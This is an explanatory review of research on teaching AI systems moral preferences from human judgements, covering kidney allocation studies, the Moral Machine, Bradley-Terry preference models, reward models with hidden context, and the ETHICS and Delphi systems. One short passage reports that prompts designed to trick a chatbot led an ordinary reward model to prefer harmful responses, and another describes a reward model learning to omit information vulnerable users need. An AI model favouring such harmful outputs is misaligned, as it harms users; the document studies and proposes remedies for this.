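# Learning Moral Preferences from Human Judgements: Inconsistent Intuitions and How People Settle Conflicts Between Them

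## What it means to learn moral preferences from people's judgements

Learning moral preferences from human judgements is a way of giving an artificial intelligence (AI) system standards of right and wrong. Researchers describe cases to people, ask what ought to happen in each, and fit a model to the answers so that the system can judge new cases. They have tried this on unavoidable self-driving car crashes and on the allocation of donated food and kidneys for transplant. This work is part of alignment, the task of getting AI systems to act in keeping with human values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides that task into a technical part, how to build values into a system so that it reliably acts on them, and a normative part, which values to build in.

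A simple case from the kidney research serves as an example throughout. One kidney is available and two patients need it. Patient A would gain twenty years of life from the transplant, has no children and did not drink. Patient B would gain ten years, has two young children and took four alcoholic drinks a day before the diagnosis. Someone who has to choose may well feel drawn to Patient A because of the extra years and Patient B's drinking, but also to Patient B because of the children.

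The case is invented, but its features are standard. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked 30 people about pairs of fictional patients who differed in these respects and in the number of serious crimes they had committed. The phrase "before the diagnosis" is included because drinking afterwards disqualifies a patient from the waiting list, as Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*. Real allocation also has to respect medical, logistical and regulatory constraints that such pairs leave out. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) put similar pairs to AI systems to isolate value judgements, and they state that they are not evaluating hospital policy.

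### Why designers ask people to judge cases

People may involve a computer in a moral decision for several reasons. Sometimes no person could step in quickly enough, as when a car is about to crash. Sometimes each decision is too trivial to bother anyone with, though thousands of them together matter a good deal; Freedman and colleagues give the example of choosing which advertisement to show online. Their own subject is kidney exchange, in which patients who have a willing but incompatible donor trade donors with one another, and finding the best set of trades is too hard a calculation to do by hand. That calculation also involves the moral question of whom to favour when two sets of trades would save equally many people. Most working exchanges already build moral judgements into their software by attaching priority weights to possible transplants, and a committee often sets those weights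 ad hoc.

The designers could write the moral part down as rules, as early work in the field did with formal logic. Rules are easy to inspect, but Chen and Xie (2026), discussing that work in *The Alignment Target Problem*, observe that they are hard to scale and inflexible when a case is new or depends on context. For example, the rule "Give the kidney to whoever gains more years" needs an exception for a patient who would gain one year less but has three children. That exception then has to be qualified if the children are grown up and living abroad.

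People can decide such cases without having a rule in mind. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Many picked "assign weights to the features and add them up" as the best description of how they had decided. When asked further, they could say which features mattered more to them, but none gave exact weights. Judgements are attractive as data because people can give them without being able to spell out how they reached them. The hope, which Gabriel sums up as "we know it when we see it", is that people supply the verdicts and a model recovers whatever pattern lies behind them.

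Chatbots have broadened the problem. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) note that people increasingly take moral questions to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A system that gives advice on any subject will encounter dilemmas that its designers did not anticipate.

### Judgements, preferences, values and conflicts

A moral judgement is a person's verdict that an act or option is right, wrong, better or worse, such as "Patient A should get the kidney rather than Patient B." If the person reaches it without conscious reasoning, it is also a moral intuition. If they decide only after working through the two patients' details, it is still a moral judgement but not an intuition.

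Unlike a single judgement, a preference is a ranking of options that a person carries from one occasion to the next, and researchers have to infer it from particular answers. Whether a preference is moral depends on the person's grounds for the ranking, so the wording of the question matters. Boerstler and colleagues asked which patient *should* receive the kidney, not which patient the participant would give it to. A woman whose friend is one of the two patients might give her friend the kidney while believing that the stranger should have it.

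A moral value is a consideration that counts for or against an option. Keswani and colleagues found six in their interviews. People favoured the patient who would gain most, the patient in most urgent need, the patient on whom more people depended, and the patient who seemed likely to look after the new organ. Some counted past irresponsible conduct against a patient. Many worried about fairness, for instance about penalising patients for obesity they could not help. Most interviewees drew on several of these values at once.

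That is how a moral conflict arises, in which one person's own values favour different options. It is easy to confuse with disagreement, in which two people favour different options and each may be sure, or with indifference, which also makes a person hesitate. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) separates conflict from indifference with a runaway trolley that must hit one of two targets. You have strong reasons on both sides if the targets are your mother and a thousand strangers, but almost none on either side if they are an old sandwich and a plastic bag. The kidney case is a conflict for anyone who cares both about years of life and about children who may lose a parent.

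### Verdicts, the values behind them, and how people settle conflicts

A designer who wants a system to judge as people do can collect three kinds of data. The easiest to collect is the verdict alone, such as "Patient A" when a person is asked to choose between two patients. With more effort, the designer can find out which values lay behind the verdict. The designer can also ask how the person reached one answer when those values conflicted, which a list of the values would not show.

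Two people, Ruth and Daniel, might both give the kidney to Patient A and mention Patient B's drinking. Ruth fears that a man who drank heavily will damage the new kidney, so she doubts he would get his ten years. Daniel instead thinks that someone who brought on his own illness has a weaker claim than someone who did not.

If Patient B had been through treatment and his doctors were confident that he would not drink again, Ruth would no longer have an objection, and she would switch to him because of the two children. Daniel would not change his judgement, because treatment does not alter the past. If instead nobody had ever warned Patient B that drinking could harm him, Daniel might relent, but Ruth would have no reason to.

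Ruth and Daniel are invented, but real people gave similar reasons in interviews that Keswani and colleagues conducted. Some treated past drinking or smoking as a guide to how the patient would behave, and one wanted such problems under control before considering the patient for a kidney. Others judged the past behaviour itself, and one said it should "absolutely matter" if the patient had been warned. Drinking came up only in open discussion, not in the pairs of patients that interviewers asked people to choose between, so the study shows that people hold both kinds of reason but not how often the difference would change their decisions. Most interviewees thought time on the waiting list was important, but their reasons also differed. Some thought a long wait suggested urgency, some thought it meant years of suffering on dialysis, and some thought it fair to serve people in order.

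A model trained only on the original pair could not distinguish Ruth from Daniel, and it would be wrong about one of them once a case involved treatment. More verdicts could distinguish them, but only if the designer thought to ask about treatment or warnings. A designer who knew Ruth's and Daniel's reasons would know to ask about these.

Knowing people's values is not enough to understand their moral preferences. In one pair from the interviews, which was close to the running case, one patient had a dependent and stood to gain ten years, while the other had no dependents and stood to gain twenty. Twelve of the 20 interviewees chose the patient with the dependent, but we learn more from how they all reached their answers than from the split.

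One person called the decision really difficult and, "in a spot of indecisiveness", based the choice on the years. Another felt that the good and bad points cancelled out and gave the kidney to whoever had waited longest. A third chose the patient with the dependent and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Several said they needed more information and might change their minds if they got it. A table of verdicts records only which patient each person chose, not these doubts.

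Some ways of settling a conflict are impossible in the kidney case, because nobody can divide a kidney. When the thing at stake is divisible, people can partly satisfy each value. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, imagine a fisherman who has caught too little to feed his sick brother, and whose neighbour has ten fish left. He might make a compromise judgement and feel that it is right to steal three of them, which helps his brother somewhat and harms the neighbour somewhat. The nearest equivalent with a single kidney is perhaps a coin toss, which Dickerson and colleagues offered in some tests as a way of expressing indecision.

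Keswani and colleagues distinguish between a system that reaches the same verdicts as a person and one that also reaches them in the same way. They point out that most earlier criticism of moral preference models concerned the verdicts. One of their interviewees was more worried about how AI systems reach their verdicts, and said of them, "They don't think like me".

### How people judge, and how a system should judge

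So far this report has described how people judge. Whether an AI system should judge in the same way is a normative question that no amount of survey data can answer. Gabriel bases this point on the philosophical distinction between facts and values. What people do or believe does not establish what anyone ought to do, because people can be mistaken. A designer who proposes to learn ethics from examples still has to decide whose examples to use, and whether to leave out those of plainly unethical people. If most respondents marked Patient B down for his drinking, a hospital would know what they think but would still have to decide whether to penalise him.

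In practice, it is easy to confuse the descriptive question with the normative one. Freedman and colleagues asked 100 people to name characteristics that a kidney policy "morally ought to take into account", and others that it ought not to. Age came up 80 times as something to count and 10 times as something to ignore. For health behaviour, such as diet and drug use, the figures were 53 and 5, and for dependents 18 and 5. These findings are descriptive, and slightly biased because the instructions had offered age as an example. The researchers then built their model on the three most popular characteristics, which left dependents out. Using a popularity count to decide what a system may consider is a normative step. The researchers called the exercise a proof of concept and said that a real scheme would have to involve doctors, policymakers and patients.

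Dickerson and colleagues instead think a system should represent the spread of plausible human judgements, including disagreement and hesitation, because kidney cases often have no single correct answer. A designer who accepted all the data in both studies would still have to choose between these aims.

Even a designer who is content to copy human judgement has to choose whose actions people are asked to judge. Chen and Xie gave 1,002 American adults a story about a runaway mine train with four miners aboard. If nobody acts, all four die, but diverting the train kills one miner on a side track. Some participants read about a repairman at the switch and others about a robot, and 71.1 per cent of each group thought it permissible to divert the train. Other participants learned that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. Among them, 61.8 per cent of those judging the robot found the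 act permissible, as did 62.9 per cent of those judging the engineers for programming it that way. When asked whether the train should be diverted, 78.7 per cent agreed for the robot with no engineers in the story and 65.3 per cent agreed for the engineers. The differences in permissibility are close to the conventional threshold of statistical significance and come from a single scenario, so their size is uncertain. But they give a designer a choice between copying what people expect of a person, of a machine, and of whoever programs the machine. Chen and Xie add that data of this kind "cannot establish moral truths".

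A similar ambiguity appeared in the kidney interviews. Keswani and colleagues told participants to imagine sitting on a hospital committee that was drawing up allocation rules. When later asked how they had decided between particular patients, many participants mixed up their own way of deciding with the policy they would recommend.

### The proposal and its two main difficulties

On this proposal, a learner (the program that fits the model) should represent both the verdicts people reach and how they settle conflicts between their own moral values. In the kidney case, it would record that a person cared about both the children and the extra years, which of the two they put first, and what change in the facts would have reversed their decision. Flanigan and Si offer a recent version that represents a person by several separate rankings, each with its own authority, instead of the usual single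 overall ranking. They argue that forcing a choice at best erases the person's inner conflict and at worst produces an arbitrary answer that the learner treats as considered. The hope is that a system that has learned how someone settles conflicts will better predict their judgements in new cases.

One difficulty is that people's judgements conflict with each other and change over time. Participants in a study by Boerstler and colleagues changed their answers to contested kidney pairs roughly 10 to 18 per cent of the time. If a person settles the same conflict differently on different days, the learner needs some basis for deciding which answer reflects the person's values, or whether both do.

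The other difficulty is where moral intuitions come from. Guzmán and colleagues attribute them to separate mental systems that natural selection shaped for dealing with relatives, trading partners and allies, and they think this is why intuitions conflict. Selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, and some philosophers argue that we have no good reason to trust moral beliefs with that sort of cause. Guzmán and colleagues hold that selection also built the mechanism people use to settle these conflicts. If they are right, the philosophers' argument also applies to that mechanism, which is what a learner would model under the proposal.

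## Fitting weights to choices between cases

The standard way to model moral preferences is to ask people to choose between two cases, many times, and then calculate from their choices how much weight they gave each feature of the cases. Researchers call the questioning preference elicitation, and each question is a pairwise comparison. The weights can then be used to score any case with the same features, including cases that nobody has judged.

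### From choices to weights

The researchers start by choosing the features that describe a case. For kidneys, these might be years of life gained, number of dependents and alcoholic drinks a day. The model cannot respond to any fact outside these features. For example, Ruth would stop objecting to Patient B once he had been through treatment, but her answers could not show this in a study that left treatment out.

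Next they generate pairs of cases. If the cases have only a few features, they can ask about every possible pair. Otherwise, they draw pairs at random or use active learning, in which a program chooses each question based on earlier answers. Active learning should require fewer questions, since the program can skip pairs whose outcome it can already predict. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested this on simulated respondents in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. Active learning needed fewer questions when the answers contained little noise and the model had roughly the right form. It did about as well as random questions when respondents made decisions very differently from how the program assumed. For example, a respondent might work through a short series of yes-or-no tests while the program tries to fit weights.

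Participants then choose between two cases at a time. In one pair from the kidney research, both patients would gain 25 years of life. Patient A works 10 hours a week, has three elderly dependents and has waited five years, while Patient B works 30 hours, has no elderly dependents and has waited one year. Studies often require participants to pick a patient even when they are torn.

The fourth step is to fit the weights. In the simplest model, the score of a case x is

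u(x) = w·x

where x lists the features of the case and w lists a weight for each. The dot means that we multiply each feature by its weight and add up the results. Suppose that a person's weights are 0.08 for each year of life gained, 0.5 for each dependent and −0.3 for each daily drink. These numbers are invented. Now take a variant of the running case in which Patient A had two drinks a day and Patient B did not drink. Patient A scores 20 × 0.08 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.0, and Patient B scores 10 × 0.08 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.8.

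People do not always choose the case with the higher score, so the model needs a rule for turning scores into chances. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of choosing an option depends on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(u(B) − u(A)))

Here the difference is 0.8, and the chance that the person chooses Patient A is about 0.31. If the scores were equal, the chance would be 0.5.

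To fit the weights, a computer searches for the values that make all the person's recorded answers, taken together, most probable. If the person chose Patient B, the weights above gave that answer a probability of 0.69, whereas weights of zero would have given it only 0.5, so this answer counts in favour of the weights above. Researchers often add a small penalty for large weights. Without it, if one set of weights fitted the person's answers perfectly, doubling the weights would always improve the fit slightly, and the search would never settle on a best set.

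The last step is to predict choices in new cases with the same formula. In the original version of the running case, Patient B had four drinks a day and Patient A had none. The same weights give Patient A 1.6 and Patient B 0.6, so the chance of choosing Patient A rises to about 0.73.

### What the weights mean

The ratio of two weights is the rate at which the model trades one feature for another. In the example, one dependent is worth 0.5 / 0.08 = 6.25 years of life, and one daily drink cancels 3.75 years. The model assigns people these rates even though few could state their own. It also assumes that enough of one good thing can always make up for a lack of another, which someone who follows a strict rule would deny.

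The overall size of the weights measures how predictable the person's choices are. If we multiply all three weights by ten, the rates of exchange stay the same, but the chance of choosing Patient A in the first pair falls from 0.31 to less than one in a thousand. If we instead divide the original weights by ten, the chance rises to 0.48, close to a coin toss. Small weights may therefore mean that the person does not care about the features, or that they care a great deal but keep changing their mind.

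Using a score of this kind, which economists also call a utility function, does not commit anyone to utilitarianism, the view that only total well-being matters. Keswani and colleagues point out that it can represent a person who scores patients lower for past misbehaviour. It cannot represent why the person does so, so it could give Ruth and Daniel the same negative weight on drinks even if their reasons differ.

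The procedure also assumes that a person can judge each pair on its own. Flanigan and Si argue that some moral concerns are about the pattern of decisions as a whole. For example, someone may want older patients to receive a fair share of all the kidneys. If asked to choose between a patient of 70 and one of 30, this person cannot answer without knowing who got the other kidneys. Whatever they answer, the program will treat it as being only about these two patients. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases can fail to reveal anything about the most extreme concerns of this type.

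### The Moral Machine

One of the largest collections of moral comparisons comes from the Moral Machine, a website that Awad, Dsouza and colleagues built as a "serious game" and described in *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018). Visitors see a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. One group dies if the car stays on course, and another dies if it swerves. Visitors choose the outcome they prefer in each of 13 such crashes per session. The site varied nine factors: humans or pets, staying on course or swerving, passengers or pedestrians, more or fewer lives, men or women, young or old, people crossing legally or jaywalking, fit or less fit, and higher or lower social status. It collected 39.6 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

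For each factor, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more often visitors spared characters with one attribute than characters with the other, averaged over everything else in the scene. They did not fit a score for each visitor. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The gap for age was 0.49, so visitors spared the younger group in roughly three out of four crashes that set young against old. Visitors also favoured people who crossed legally, people of higher status, fit people and women, and they had weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for letting the car stay on course.

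Nearly half a million visitors filled in a survey about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. These traits made little difference to their preferences, and none reversed one. For example, both men and women preferred to spare women, though women did so more strongly. Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their nine preferences and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern cluster contains countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* describes the Southern cluster as broadly Central and South America and places once under French leadership. The preferences mostly had the same direction in all three clusters but differed in strength, and the preference for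 saving more lives was strongest in the West.

These results describe the people who chose to visit the website, and they do not settle what a car should do. On one point they conflict with the only official guidance at the time, a German ethics commission's 2017 ruling that cars must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues do not conclude that the commission was wrong. They say that a government that gives children no special status will have to explain its reasons and should expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

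### Systems built on such choices

According to *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022), Awad said that the experiment was originally meant only to describe people's preferences. But several team members also worked on a project that used the same data to automate decisions. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues note that philosophers have not agreed on ethical principles that a programmer could write down. They propose settling dilemmas by vote instead, using models of people because there is no time to consult a million voters before a crash.

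Noothigattu and colleagues took 18.3 million comparisons from 1.3 million visitors and fitted a separate set of weights to each visitor, using a close relative of the Bradley-Terry model. They then averaged all the weights into one summary model. They prove that with a summary model of this kind, the car's choice of voting rule hardly matters, even though different rules can elect different winners in general. Under most familiar rules, the option with the highest average score wins or ties for first place, so the car only has to calculate one score per option.

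The summary model picked the same winner as a vote among the individual models in 98.2 per cent of tests with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten, so averaging loses little. These tests don't measure whether the individual models matched the visitors' own preferences, and they may not have, since each visitor had answered only about 14 questions. In simulations with ten features, models fitted to 30 answers per voter picked the same winner as the voters' true preferences 84 per cent of the time, rising to 92 per cent with 100 answers. Noothigattu and colleagues expect many individual errors to cancel out in the average. However, averaging gives more influence to people who answer more consistently, because more predictable people have larger weights.

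One remedy for having so few answers from each person is to use other people's answers as well. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) does this with a hierarchical Bayesian model, which assumes that each person's weights vary around the average weights of a group, such as a country. The model estimates each person's weights at the same time as the group's average, the spread around it and which weights tend to go together. Suppose that a Danish visitor has never judged a crash involving a pregnant woman. The model starts from the Danish average for pregnant women. If this visitor has been unusually keen to save babies, and Danes who save babies also tend to save pregnant women, the model raises its estimate of the visitor's weight for pregnant women.

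Kim and colleagues tested the model on people who had completed a full session, fitting it to each person's first eight answers and predicting the other five. It predicted those answers better than a model that gave everyone the same weights and better than one that fitted each person separately. As they added people, up to 128, its predictions for each person kept improving, while those of the separately fitted models did not.

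Kim and colleagues also checked the model against how long people took to answer. Among 1,727 American visitors, answers were slower in the crashes where the model put the chance of swerving close to a half. They take this as evidence that the model represents how people resolve dilemmas, but the evidence is rather indirect. The slower answers suggest that the model can predict which cases are hard, but many ways of deciding would make the same cases hard. Kim and colleagues also describe people in these cases as indifferent between the options, although someone with strong reasons on both sides would presumably be slow as well.

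Freedman and colleagues applied the method to a less hypothetical choice, between two patients. They described each patient by three features with two values each: aged 30 or 70, one drink a month or five a day before the diagnosis, and either otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission. This gave eight kinds of patient and 28 possible pairs, and 289 people judged every pair. The young, healthy, light drinker was chosen in 94.0 per cent of comparisons, and the old, heavy drinker with cancer in 6.4 per cent.

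Freedman and colleagues fitted a Bradley-Terry score to each kind of patient and set the highest at 1. These scores are on a different scale from u(x) above: the chance of choosing one patient over another is that patient's score divided by the sum of both scores. The runner-up, who differed from the favourite only in having had cancer, scored 0.236, so the predicted chance of choosing the favourite over the runner-up is about 81 per cent. The scores measure only how reliably people choose one patient over the other, so they don't show that people value the favourite's life four times as much. Even a trivial difference between patients could produce a large gap in scores if everyone agreed on it. Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties between sets of trades that would save the greatest possible number of patients. They had never asked anyone to compare different numbers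 of patients, such as two of one kind against three of another, so they thought it wrong to let the scores decide such cases.

Even so, using the scores to break ties had a large effect on who found a match. Freedman and colleagues simulated five years of a kidney exchange 20 times, with and without the scores. About 62 per cent of patients found a match either way. Without the scores, the chance was roughly the same for all eight kinds of patient. With them, the most favoured kind found a match nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the difference was among patients who were already hard to match because of their own or their donor's blood type. The results barely changed when the scores were replaced with others that kept the same order but were nearly equal. In this use, an error in the order could leave a patient without a kidney, while errors in the exact weights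 would matter little.

### Reward models and hidden context

Developers use the same mathematics to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers fit a reward model, which gives each response a score, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. The reward model is a large neural network rather than a short list of weights, but developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry formula.

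Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, ask what such a model learns when the data leave out something that influenced the answers, such as who gave them, what standard that person was applying, or what mood they were in. They call this missing information hidden context. They prove that when context is hidden, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly at random, and a model flexible enough to give each option any score.

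In an invented example, three patients, C, D and E, need a kidney, and C is a heavy drinker. Sixty per cent of respondents rank the patients by years of life gained, in the order C, D, E. The other 40 per cent refuse to put a heavy drinker ahead of anyone else and rank them D, E, C. The data do not record which group a respondent belongs to.

| Patient | Years gained | Drinks a day | Wins against the other two | Average |
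|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 20 | 3 | 60% against D, 60% against E | 60% |
| D | 15 | 0 | 40% against C, 100% against E | 70% |
| E | 10 | 0 | 40% against C, 0% against D | 20% |

Most respondents prefer Patient C to each of the others, but Patient D has the highest average, so a Bradley-Terry model gives Patient D the highest score. It predicts that about 58 per cent of people will choose D over C, but only 40 per cent did. If the researchers had never included Patient E, the model would have put C first. So the model's ranking of two patients can depend on which other patients were in the study.

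Patient D may be a sensible choice, since one group ranks D first and the other ranks D second. But nobody decided to use this voting rule, and it gives people a reason to lie. If everyone who goes by years claimed to prefer Patient E to Patient D, D's average would drop to 40 per cent and Patient C would win.

Comparisons also leave out how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, most of whom come from well-off families. The well-off students would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for poor students, while the few poor students badly need the information. A reward model trained on their comparisons learns to favour answers that omit the grant. Averaging the benefit to each user would favour including it, but Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can reliably recover that average from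 comparisons alone. They do not claim that the average is always better, since the people with the most extreme preferences can end up determining the result. When the hidden influences act on all options alike, as ordinary random error might, the fitted scores do rank the options correctly.

So far the hidden context has been a difference between people, but the same proof applies to a single person. Suppose one respondent decides by years on 60 per cent of occasions and by drinking on the other 40 per cent. The table would be the same, and the model would again favour Patient D, whom this person would put first only when deciding by drinking. Fitting a separate model to each person, as Noothigattu and colleagues did, does not solve this problem.

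Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that reveals when people's judgements conflict, although a designer still has to find out why. Their model gives each option a range of scores, which is wide when the judgements conflict. They tested it on a dataset in which some people had judged which chatbot response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. Without being told about the two standards, the model attributed much more of the variation to hidden context in the combined data than in either half. They then tried prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful responses. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response 25 per cent of the time. A version of the new model that scored each response near the bottom of its range did so 13 per cent of the time, and was almost as good at judging helpfulness.

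### Artificial dilemmas and real decisions

Critics often object that we can learn little about real driving or medicine from choices like these. A driver almost never has to choose between two groups of people whose ages and jobs are known and whose deaths are certain. *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that critics have called the Moral Machine simplistic and too much like a game. Its format also rules out answers that people might prefer. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey in which people wanted the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this led to the best outcome. Visitors to the Moral Machine could not choose this because the brakes had failed in its scenarios. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that their data contain no probabilities or degrees of harm.

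Awad and colleagues reply that it does not matter how rare these dilemmas are, because we need to agree in advance on what a car should do if one occurs. This is a fair reason to ask the question, but it does not show that people would give the same answer in a realistic setting. There is some evidence from virtual reality that they would. Cecchini and colleagues cite a study in which people drove a simulated car towards several obstacles at once and had to choose which to avoid. The drivers also favoured humans over animals, larger groups over individuals, and the young over the old. Another study found no significant difference between written, video and virtual-reality versions of sacrificial choices. So the main preferences probably do not come from the cartoon format.

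Using weights fitted to Moral Machine data is harder to defend for ordinary driving. Cecchini and colleagues showed professional ethicists and members of the public everyday traffic scenes in which nobody's life was at risk. They varied the driver's character, whether the driver obeyed the rules, and whether there was a collision. Character had a strong and consistent effect on how acceptable people found the driving, while the effects of rules and collisions were less robust. Here the format did make a difference, though not in a consistent direction. The Moral Machine weights would be of little help with such scenes, because the data include nothing about how the car was being driven beforehand. *How does the method change what we measure?* argues more modestly that studies of crash dilemmas can inform public debate and supply starting values for a model, but do not specify how a car should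 behave.

The objection is weaker for kidneys, because allocation systems do choose between patients and exchanges do face ties. The descriptions of the patients are still artificial. Freedman and colleagues say that a real scheme would need finer categories and expert advice, for instance on the prognosis for someone whose skin cancer is in remission. Their respondents compared only patients aged 30 and 70. A model could score a patient aged 50, but the score would be a guess, because no respondent judged such a patient.

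## Training language models on written moral judgements

Researchers can describe each case to a language model in ordinary text, so they do not need to choose a list of features in advance. If Patient B has been through treatment for his drinking, they only have to add a sentence saying so.

People write or collect short descriptions of conduct, and other people label each one, for instance as wrong or not wrong. Researchers then fine-tune a language model that has already learned general patterns from a large amount of text, adjusting it until it gives a high probability to the labels people chose. Finally, they test the model on descriptions that were not in the training data.

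The best-known systems of this kind date from 2020 to 2023, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. But anyone who trains a model on moral labels still has to choose whom to ask and which cases to include, and we can see the effects of those choices in these systems.

### ETHICS and the choice of clear-cut cases

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of over 130,000 examples for testing whether a language model can predict ordinary moral judgements. Four of its five parts are based on theories in moral philosophy, and the fifth covers everyday intuitions.

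| Part | What the model has to predict | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable | Claims of the form "X deserves Y because of Z" |
| Virtue ethics | Whether a person in a story shows a given character trait | A woman who gets too much change and returns it is honest |
| Deontology (duties and rules) | Whether an excuse justifies refusing a request, or whether a duty belongs to a role | A teacher should give students feedback but need not cook them dinner |
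| Utilitarianism | Which of two experiences is more pleasant | Biting into a sour apple is better than biting into a detergent pod |
| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator clearly should not have acted as described | "I broke into a building" counts as wrong |

The utilitarian part uses the same formula as the Bradley-Terry model, with the language model supplying the scores. One model strangely scored winning $100,000 higher (15.2) than winning $101,000 (14.9). It also scored "My cup is half full" at 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" at −1.7, so its scores depended on wording as well as on the situation described.

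Crowd workers wrote most of the examples, often in pairs that differed by only a few words, so that a model could not succeed by spotting suspicious vocabulary. Other workers then relabelled the examples, and Hendrycks and colleagues discarded any that the workers disagreed on. Longer stories came from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers kept only stories with at least 100 votes and 95 per cent agreement. They also avoided asking workers about divisive subjects such as mercy killing.

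The filter makes sense for a test of basic moral knowledge, because we cannot mark a model down for choosing either side of a case that splits people evenly. But it also removes most of the moral conflicts that people find hard. It would have excluded the kidney pair that divided the interviewees. Some conflicts remain, such as the one between a request and an excuse for refusing it, but only where nearly everyone settles them the same way. A model could therefore score well on ETHICS without learning anything about how people settle contested cases.

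The best model in 2020 averaged 71 per cent on the ordinary test and 48 per cent on a harder version, where random guessing would have scored 24. Hendrycks and colleagues also collected about 1,000 stories that had split Reddit's voters, to test whether models trained on clear-cut cases could recognise when people would disagree. Given one story of each kind, the three models they tested were less certain about the contested one only 56 to 69 per cent of the time, where chance would be 50.

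*JETHICS* (2025) produced a Japanese dataset that has the same five parts as ETHICS and also excludes cases where the labels disagree. The short commonsense examples from ETHICS became part of the training data for a more ambitious system.

### Delphi

In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) presented Delphi, a system that gives a moral verdict on whatever situation a user types in. The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online as a research demonstration in October 2021, and a version of the paper later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

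Delphi learned from 1.7 million examples that Jiang and colleagues compiled from existing collections of crowd workers' judgements. About 87 per cent come from one collection, Social Chemistry, which contains 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "it's rude to run the blender at 5am". Workers wrote these rules about situations taken from Reddit, an advice column and a set of short stories. There are more examples than rules because Jiang and colleagues could turn one rule into several examples, such as a statement and a question, with or without the background situation. They also reversed some rules automatically to produce statements that Delphi should reject.

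For each situation, Delphi predicts whether people would call the act good, bad or a matter of personal discretion, and adds a short phrase such as "It's rude". Its verdict can change when the user adds a detail. Delphi labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It labels ignoring a friend's phone call rude, but ignoring it during working hours okay. Nobody had given Delphi a list of features that included the purpose of an act or the time of day.

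On examples held back from training, Delphi predicted the right judgement 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, a general language model from 2020. However, the test examples came from the same collections as the training examples, so the score measures how well Delphi predicted more labels of the same kind from the same sort of people. It could be lower for other people or other ways of asking.

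The bear example involves a moral conflict, and Delphi settles it as most people would. But we cannot tell from the verdict how Delphi reached it. Delphi may have learned that a child's life matters more than a bear's, or only that people usually approve of acts described as saving a child.

*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) tested Delphi by asking about the same principle in several ways, using questionnaires adapted from those psychologists use to study people's morals. Delphi rejected both the claim that an action can never be wrong if it conforms to society's traditions and the claim that such an action may be wrong, although one of the two must be true. It also disagreed with every statement that harming someone can be justified for the greater good, yet it approved of diverting a runaway streetcar so that it would kill one worker instead of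 five. It disapproved of pushing a man in front of the streetcar when that was the only way to stop it. People also object more to pushing than to pulling a switch, so Delphi may have copied that difference accurately, but its approval of diverting the streetcar still conflicts with its questionnaire answers.

Delphi also had trouble telling morals from manners. Fraser and colleagues gave it 16 descriptions of odd but harmless behaviour, such as putting ketchup all over a Caesar salad. People had given these an average rating of 0.2 on a wrongness scale from 0 to 4, but Delphi called 11 of them wrong. The cause is probably its training data, which include many rules about rudeness alongside rules about serious wrongs.

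Despite these failures, Fraser and colleagues found Delphi's overall outlook surprisingly consistent. They accept that people contradict themselves, but they quote the philosopher Jaques's remark about the Moral Machine that "an algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy," and they expect more consistency from a machine.

### Combining judgements that contradict each other

Some critics think that better data would not solve the problem. Fraser and colleagues cite Talat and colleagues (2021), who argue that morality is too complex and open-ended for a machine to learn, and that the average of many people's judgements tends to reflect the majority or the status quo, which is not necessarily correct. Fraser and colleagues drew on this criticism when they predicted that averaging over different people would give Delphi inconsistent principles.

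An invented example shows how this can happen even if every respondent is consistent. Ana, Ben and Carla each judge three statements:

| | Lying is always wrong | Praising a haircut you dislike is lying | Praising a haircut you dislike is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

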